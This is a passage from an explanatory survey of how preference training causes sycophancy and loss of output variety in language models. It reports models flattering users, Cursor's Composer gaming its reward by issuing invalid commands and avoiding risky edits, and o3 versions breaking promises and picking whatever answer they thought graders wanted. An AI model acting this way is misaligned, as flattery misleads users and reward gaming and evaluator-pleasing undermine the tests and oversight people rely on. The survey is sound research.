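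Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They studied 13 versions of open models and found that two sycophantic behaviours emerged at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text already leaned towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and leaned further if a professor had suggested it. But those they could test mostly kept their answer when a user objected without giving a reason. The tendency to give way to such objections appeared after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

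Preference training can thus amplify sycophancy, but the amount depends on the comparisons, and developers may introduce much of it earlier in training. Other models wrote and selected the preferred answers for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, so the results are better evidence about the training method than about what human raters prefer. Many of the supervised fine-tuning examples also came from models that had already gone through preference training, so those examples may reflect earlier raters' preferences.

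### What flattery does to users

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, and found that the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the community had judged against the poster, so the human rate of siding with the poster was zero by construction. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. In one case described by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

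The three experiments then compared people who got a flattering answer with people who got a critical one. The table shows the estimated difference on a seven-point scale.

| Effect of the flattering answer | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, human or AI label (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
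| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to return for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People therefore preferred the answers that made them less willing to apologize. A friendlier tone made no significant difference to how they judged the conflict. Telling them that the answer came from an AI made them trust it less, but also made no significant difference to their judgement. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

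These experiments don't fully establish the third premise. They had no neutral group, so critical answers may have caused part of the difference by lowering people's confidence. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took neutral answers as approval. In the imagined conflicts, the Reddit community had judged the person to be in the wrong, so becoming more confident was probably a mistake. Nobody had judged the real conflicts, and some of those participants may have had nothing to apologize for. The study also measured intentions right after one conversation, so it can't show whether any relationship suffered.

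### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had concluded something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

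OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. On 2 May, OpenAI explained further that the update had combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights or any measurements.

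This example shows how an extra signal could do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while a second signal, based on users' clicks, scores the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer leads by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 points. If that weight falls to 50%, the flattering answer leads by 0.25 points. The ranking reverses once the weight drops below 60%, even though neither signal has changed.

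OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy. The company chose to act on the users' approval despite the testers' unease.

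The favourable user tests suggest that the training produced answers people approved of, at least briefly, and that this wasn't simply over-optimisation, in which people would have disliked the new answers. But OpenAI also says it monitored user feedback, among other signals, over the weekend before deciding to withdraw the update. People may have judged the model differently after several conversations than after one answer, or the wider public may have differed from the test group, but it isn't clear from the published accounts which explanation is right.

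### Learning from users' behaviour

Clicks on a thumb button are one kind of live user signal, a measure of approval that a company collects while people use its product. They come from a self-selected group and record how an answer feels at the time. What users do next can be more informative. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the code editor Cursor trains a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

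0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so it pays to make one only when p is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Cursor later applied the idea to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Daily Dose of DS dates the project to March 2026. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the company turns users' reactions into rewards, retrains and tests the model, and can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison conducted with real users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

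Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Later the model began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures, and the second by changing the reward after noticing that the model was making fewer edits.

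Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that raising a reward that truly captures what users want must improve the model. Their argument is more plausible for code than for personal advice. A programmer whose software breaks will probably delete the faulty edit. Someone whom a chatbot has talked out of apologizing to a friend will give it a good rating, and may never connect the advice with the later loss of the friendship.

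### Models that side with their grader

A model trained on approval may learn a more general strategy than flattery, which is to work out what its grader (the system that scores its outputs) will reward and produce that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that pursues the developer's intention whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended.

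The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run without safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each on synthetic documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents saying the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

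| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the columns grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended far more on what the grader supposedly wanted. Across 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly adopted the programming style the grader supposedly preferred, though the strength of the trend varied by test.

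The run did not test preference training, so it doesn't show that human ratings cause reward-seeking, and the versions studied were not finished products. But it does show how a model could pass a test for sycophancy and still be sycophantic. If the model recognizes the test and infers that the grader wants candour, it may be candid there and still flatter users whose approval seems to count. Højmark and colleagues saw models treat the choice between grader and user as a trap and pick whichever answer they thought the evaluators wanted.

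### Remedies

Developers can give more weight to how satisfied people are later, as OpenAI promised after the rollback, but this is hard to measure well. Whether users come back is easy to record, but participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more willing to return to the chatbot that flattered them. Asking people a month later whether the advice worked would be better, though it would produce far fewer ratings and still miss harm they never noticed.

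A second approach is to test for sycophancy before release and hold back any model that fails. OpenAI promised to do this even when user tests look good, to take its testers' impressions more seriously, and to let volunteers try some versions early. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require such audits, because companies have little commercial reason to remove something that users like. Tests that only count how often a model switches answers can mislead. Yao and colleagues point out that a model switches only when the user's influence outweighs its confidence in its own answer. Later training makes models more confident, which makes their wrong answers harder to correct. They may also switch less often while still giving the user's opinion just as much weight.

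Penalizing agreement acts on the reward itself. Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy on a prompt is

λ = β × ln(average of exp(r/β) for agreeing answers / average of exp(r/β) for corrections),

or zero if this is negative. In the example where raters chose agreement 60% of the time, λ is 0.41, exactly the agreeing answer's lead. They prove that this changes the trained generator as little as possible, but they didn't test it in training. The penalty requires a detector that can recognize both agreement and false beliefs, and a generator may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. It also only prevents an increase. If Yang and colleagues are right that much of the sycophancy is already there before preference training, developers also need to change the earlier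 training data.

A written standard can explicitly prohibit flattery. But OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the sycophantic April update, which shows that a standard has little effect unless the rewards and release tests enforce it. AI judges could apply the standard in place of human raters, but they may pass on their own sycophancy.

### Is it paternalistic to overrule users?

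A company that withholds encouraging answers from people who like them seems to be claiming to know their interests better than they do. That claim is especially hard to defend in personal matters, where no one can look up the right answer and a developer's idea of good advice may only reflect its own culture. OpenAI acknowledged that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users, and promised them more control over ChatGPT's personality.

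The best reply is that many users haven't chosen flattery. Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They rated it highly because they thought they were getting an outside opinion, so their ratings don't show that they would have wanted a chatbot that just agreed with them. A candid answer gives them the outside opinion they came for.

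This reply doesn't apply to someone who knowingly asks for encouragement, such as a nervous speaker about to go on stage. A chatbot can encourage the speaker, with as much warmth and in whatever tone the speaker likes, without saying that a factual error in the talk is correct. Personal conflicts like those in the experiments are harder, because the chatbot is given only one side's account. Routine criticism would be no more accurate there than routine praise, and a candid answer may have to start with what the other person would say.

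## Loss of variety in outputs

Raters compare single answers, so their ratings can't show whether a model repeats itself across answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model asked to write a short story beginning "Without a goodbye". In all three attempts, a woman called Elara vanishes, her side of the bed is cold, and a man called Liam is left behind. A rater who read only one of these stories might have liked it.

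"Loss of variety" can mean three things:

- **Repetition:** one generator gives nearly the same output every time it gets the same prompt.
- **Sameness across models:** generators from different companies give similar outputs.
- **Loss of minority tastes:** the outputs that a minority of people prefer become rare or disappear.

Different kinds of variety loss don't always occur together. A generator could write a hundred different jokes that are all puns, which wouldn't help someone who dislikes puns. Two generators could also each repeat a single answer, with each repeating a different one.

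### Narrowing with a correct reward model

A generator can lose variety even when its reward model is accurate. In the earlier example, 70% of raters preferred A to B, and the reference model wrote each half the time. Training at β = 0.1 then made the generator write A 99.98% of the time.

The result also depends on what the reference model wrote before.

| A's share in the reference model | A's share after training, β = 1 | A's share after training, β = 0.1 |
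|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 21% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 70% | 99.98% |
| 90% | 95% | 99.998% |

A β of 1 therefore reproduces the raters' split only if the reference model did not already favor one side. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that such narrowing is the correct solution to the objective developers chose, so a better algorithm would only reach it more reliably. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure toward narrower outputs to maximizing average reward. On this account, the KL penalty only opposes that pressure and needs careful tuning.

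### Preference collapse

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case preference collapse, where minority preferences have almost no effect on the generator's outputs. They attribute much of this to the reference model. When they drew pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, the reference model usually gave one of the two nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Length may be the reason, since a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one.

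Their correction replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for improbable outputs, so that training maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − ln P_new(y | x).

The best generator then produces each output with probability proportional to exp(r), regardless of the reference model's probabilities. In the example above, that gives 70% A and 30% B.

This version failed on real text because almost all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and the bonus rewards the generator for spreading its probability over them. With a small model, OPT-1.3B, perplexity (roughly, the number of likely options for the next token) reached about 2,300, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the bonus only to answers that are reasonably probable under the reference model, and kept the KL penalty for the rest. This reduced the mismatch between the generator's preferences and the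 reward model's by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

However, the corrected generator was less varied in the Llama test at β = 1. Its entropy, which measures how widely a generator spreads its probability, was 0.79, compared with 1.05 under standard RLHF. Its answers were also longer (254 tokens versus 108), and its perplexity was higher (5.6 versus 4.8). Protecting minority tastes is a different goal from avoiding repetition, and a method can improve one while worsening the other.

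Whether a generator should match the raters' split is also debatable. If each user sees one answer, a generator that always writes A pleases 70% of them, while one that writes A 70% of the time pleases only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Matching is more useful when people can ask again. In four tries, someone who prefers B would have a 76% chance of getting it at least once, compared with less than 0.1% from the generator trained at β = 0.1. If the 70% reflects individual raters' indecision, there is no distinct minority that prefers B.

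### Raters' liking for familiar wording

A second cause lies in the ratings themselves. Zhang and colleagues call it typicality bias, a tendency to favour text that is familiar and predictable. They model the reward as

r(x, y) = true quality + α × ln P_reference(y | x),

where a base model's probability for a text stands for how typical it is. To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores, the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07.

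In the exact solution to the KL-limited objective, such a bias raises the reference model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. Suppose two one-word answers are equally good and the reference model gives them 60% and 40%. Without the bias, training would leave these shares unchanged. With α = 0.57, they become 65% and 35% when β = 1, and 94% and 6% when β = 0.1.

There is good evidence that raters favor more probable answers, but the size of this bias is uncertain. Even when two answers were equally correct, the more probable one may also have been clearer. The researchers measured probability per token, so their estimate doesn't apply directly to whole texts. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that the effect persists as preference data grow, so collecting more ratings wouldn't help. Raters may even be right about each answer, since a familiar joke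 can be the better of two, but the harm comes when the model tells everyone the same joke.

### Variety at each stage of training

Some developers publish a copy of their model from each stage of training, so researchers can see at which stage variety falls. Zhang and colleagues had versions of Tülu 3 continue poems, and measured diversity as 100% minus the average similarity between the continuations. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", each requiring a one-word reply, and measured the entropy of the answers. An entropy of zero would mean a model always gave the same answer.

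| Stage | Poems, Tülu 3 70B (diversity) | One-word answers, OLMo 3.1 32B (entropy) | One-word answers, Tülu 3 8B (entropy) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model | 45.4% | 3.19 | 3.92 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 20.8% | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| After preference training (DPO) | 10.8% | 1.15 | 2.88 |
| After further reinforcement learning | – | 1.09 | 3.00 |

In every column, variety fell most during supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then halved the remaining variety in poems but barely changed it in one-word answers, so its effect seems to depend on the task. Part of the drop from supervised fine-tuning is harmless, because a base model often doesn't answer the question, and its irrelevant continuations count as variety.

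Preference training can make a clichéd answer rarer. Across 105 models, 46% of the replies to "Pick a word" were "serendipity". The OLMo 3.1 32B base model never gave this answer in 199 attempts. After supervised fine-tuning, the model gave it 14% of the time, but preference training cut this to 7%.

He and colleagues report that the diversity of an image generator's outputs collapses as the generator exploits its reward. They also tested a small diffusion model on an artificial task whose good outputs lay in several separate clusters. The model collapsed onto some of the clusters when β was small, and kept its variety but failed to raise the reward when β was large.

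### Do different models sound alike?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared answers from 25 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For answers from the same model, the average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases.

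These figures are hard to interpret without a comparison. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20–32% of pairs expressing different ideas also exceeded 0.8, because answers to one prompt share a topic and format. The pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so shared topic and format explain only part of the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that the original study never measured how similar people's answers would be.

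Parikh compared models with people by counting exact words, which avoids the problem of measuring similarity. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' answers for a tree, but only 31% of people named it first. Across 20 categories, the top answer averaged 69% among models and 36% among people. The comparison is imperfect because the human data came from American undergraduates around 2004, who were listing as many examples as they could. People were more uniform than the models on one question, where 66% named the United States as a country.

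This sameness cannot all be attributed to preference ratings. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data and text written by other models as possible causes. Developers' choices after pretraining also matter a great deal. DeepSeek's V3-0324 gave the same word all eight times in 35 of Parikh's 96 categories, while V3.2, which descends from the same base model, did so in 7.

### Lost, or harder to elicit?

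Some of the missing variety is still in the model. Zhang and colleagues recover some of it with verbalized sampling, a prompt that asks for five answers and the probability of each. After preference training, the diversity of Tülu's poems was about 30% with this prompt and 10.8% with an ordinary request, compared with 45.4% for the base model.

Most of the benefit may come from asking for several answers at once. People rated how different the two outputs in each pair were on a scale of 1 to 4.

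| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One answer at a time | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| Several answers together | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| Several answers with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking the model to give probabilities with its answers made little difference. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this method, called verbalized sampling, did about as well as simply asking for many answers, or worse. When GPT-4o produced 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 93% of the valid answers with the plain request and 87% when also asked for probabilities. Asking for a set of answers can also lower their quality, though Zhang and colleagues found that the drop was smaller for larger models.

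According to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models can describe a range of answers but fail to reproduce it when they answer one call at a time. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses them to simulate survey respondents. Asking for something unusual doesn't restore the full range. When Parikh asked 44 models for "an unusual fruit", the number of different fruits rose from 4 to 12, but durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers.

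### When narrowing helps

A model that names the capital of France correctly 72% of the time should become less varied, as should one that sometimes gives dangerous medical advice or writes code that fails its tests. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* therefore defines collapse relative to a target, and finds that some models are more varied than their target, so more variety would make them worse.

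A developer can start by separating prompts with one right answer from those with many. When Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort real chatbot queries this way, it classified 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as closed. For open-ended prompts, raters can compare the outputs that training made rare with those that replaced them. If the rare ones lose almost every time, the narrowing was an improvement. If the result is close to even, the generator has lost variety for little gain in quality. Asking the same raters again would show whether a stable minority prefers the rare outputs or people don't mind which they get.

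How much the loss of variety matters also depends on how the model is used. Someone who wants one good wedding toast may be happy with the most popular kind, but a website that writes toasts for thousands of couples needs variety, and so does anyone using a chatbot to brainstorm.

### Training for variety

To limit the loss of variety, developers can change the training data or the reward. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one method, DivPO, that keeps rare, high-quality answers when selecting training examples. Another, CRPO, rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

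GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the reward of good answers that the reference model seldom writes. If the reference model gives two equally good answers probabilities of 99% and 1%, the rare one needs a bonus of β × ln 99 (0.46 at β = 0.1) to become as likely as the other. They report more diversity with no loss of quality.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that outcomes appear in proportion to their rewards. This suits rewards with a meaningful zero, such as test scores, but not Bradley–Terry scores, whose zero point is arbitrary. Adding ten to scores of 2 and 1 would change the generator's split from 2:1 to 12:11.

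For images, He and colleagues give extra credit to outputs that are both good and unlike the others in their group, but limit it so that a below-average image can't count as a success. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, encourage exploration only in the middle of denoising, after the picture's structure has begun to form but before it is fixed. They report an 8.5% gain in diversity along with higher reward scores.

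The methods' inventors wrote these reports, and "no loss of quality" depends on who or what judges quality. A single reward model measures minority tastes poorly. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each example and found that reward models tracked human ratings less well where people's tastes diverged, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. If 30% of people love an answer and the rest dislike it, a filter based on the average score may discard it before any bonus for variety can apply. Li and colleagues' worry about bland Community Notes involves the same difficulty, because a note needs broad approval before its originality can count.
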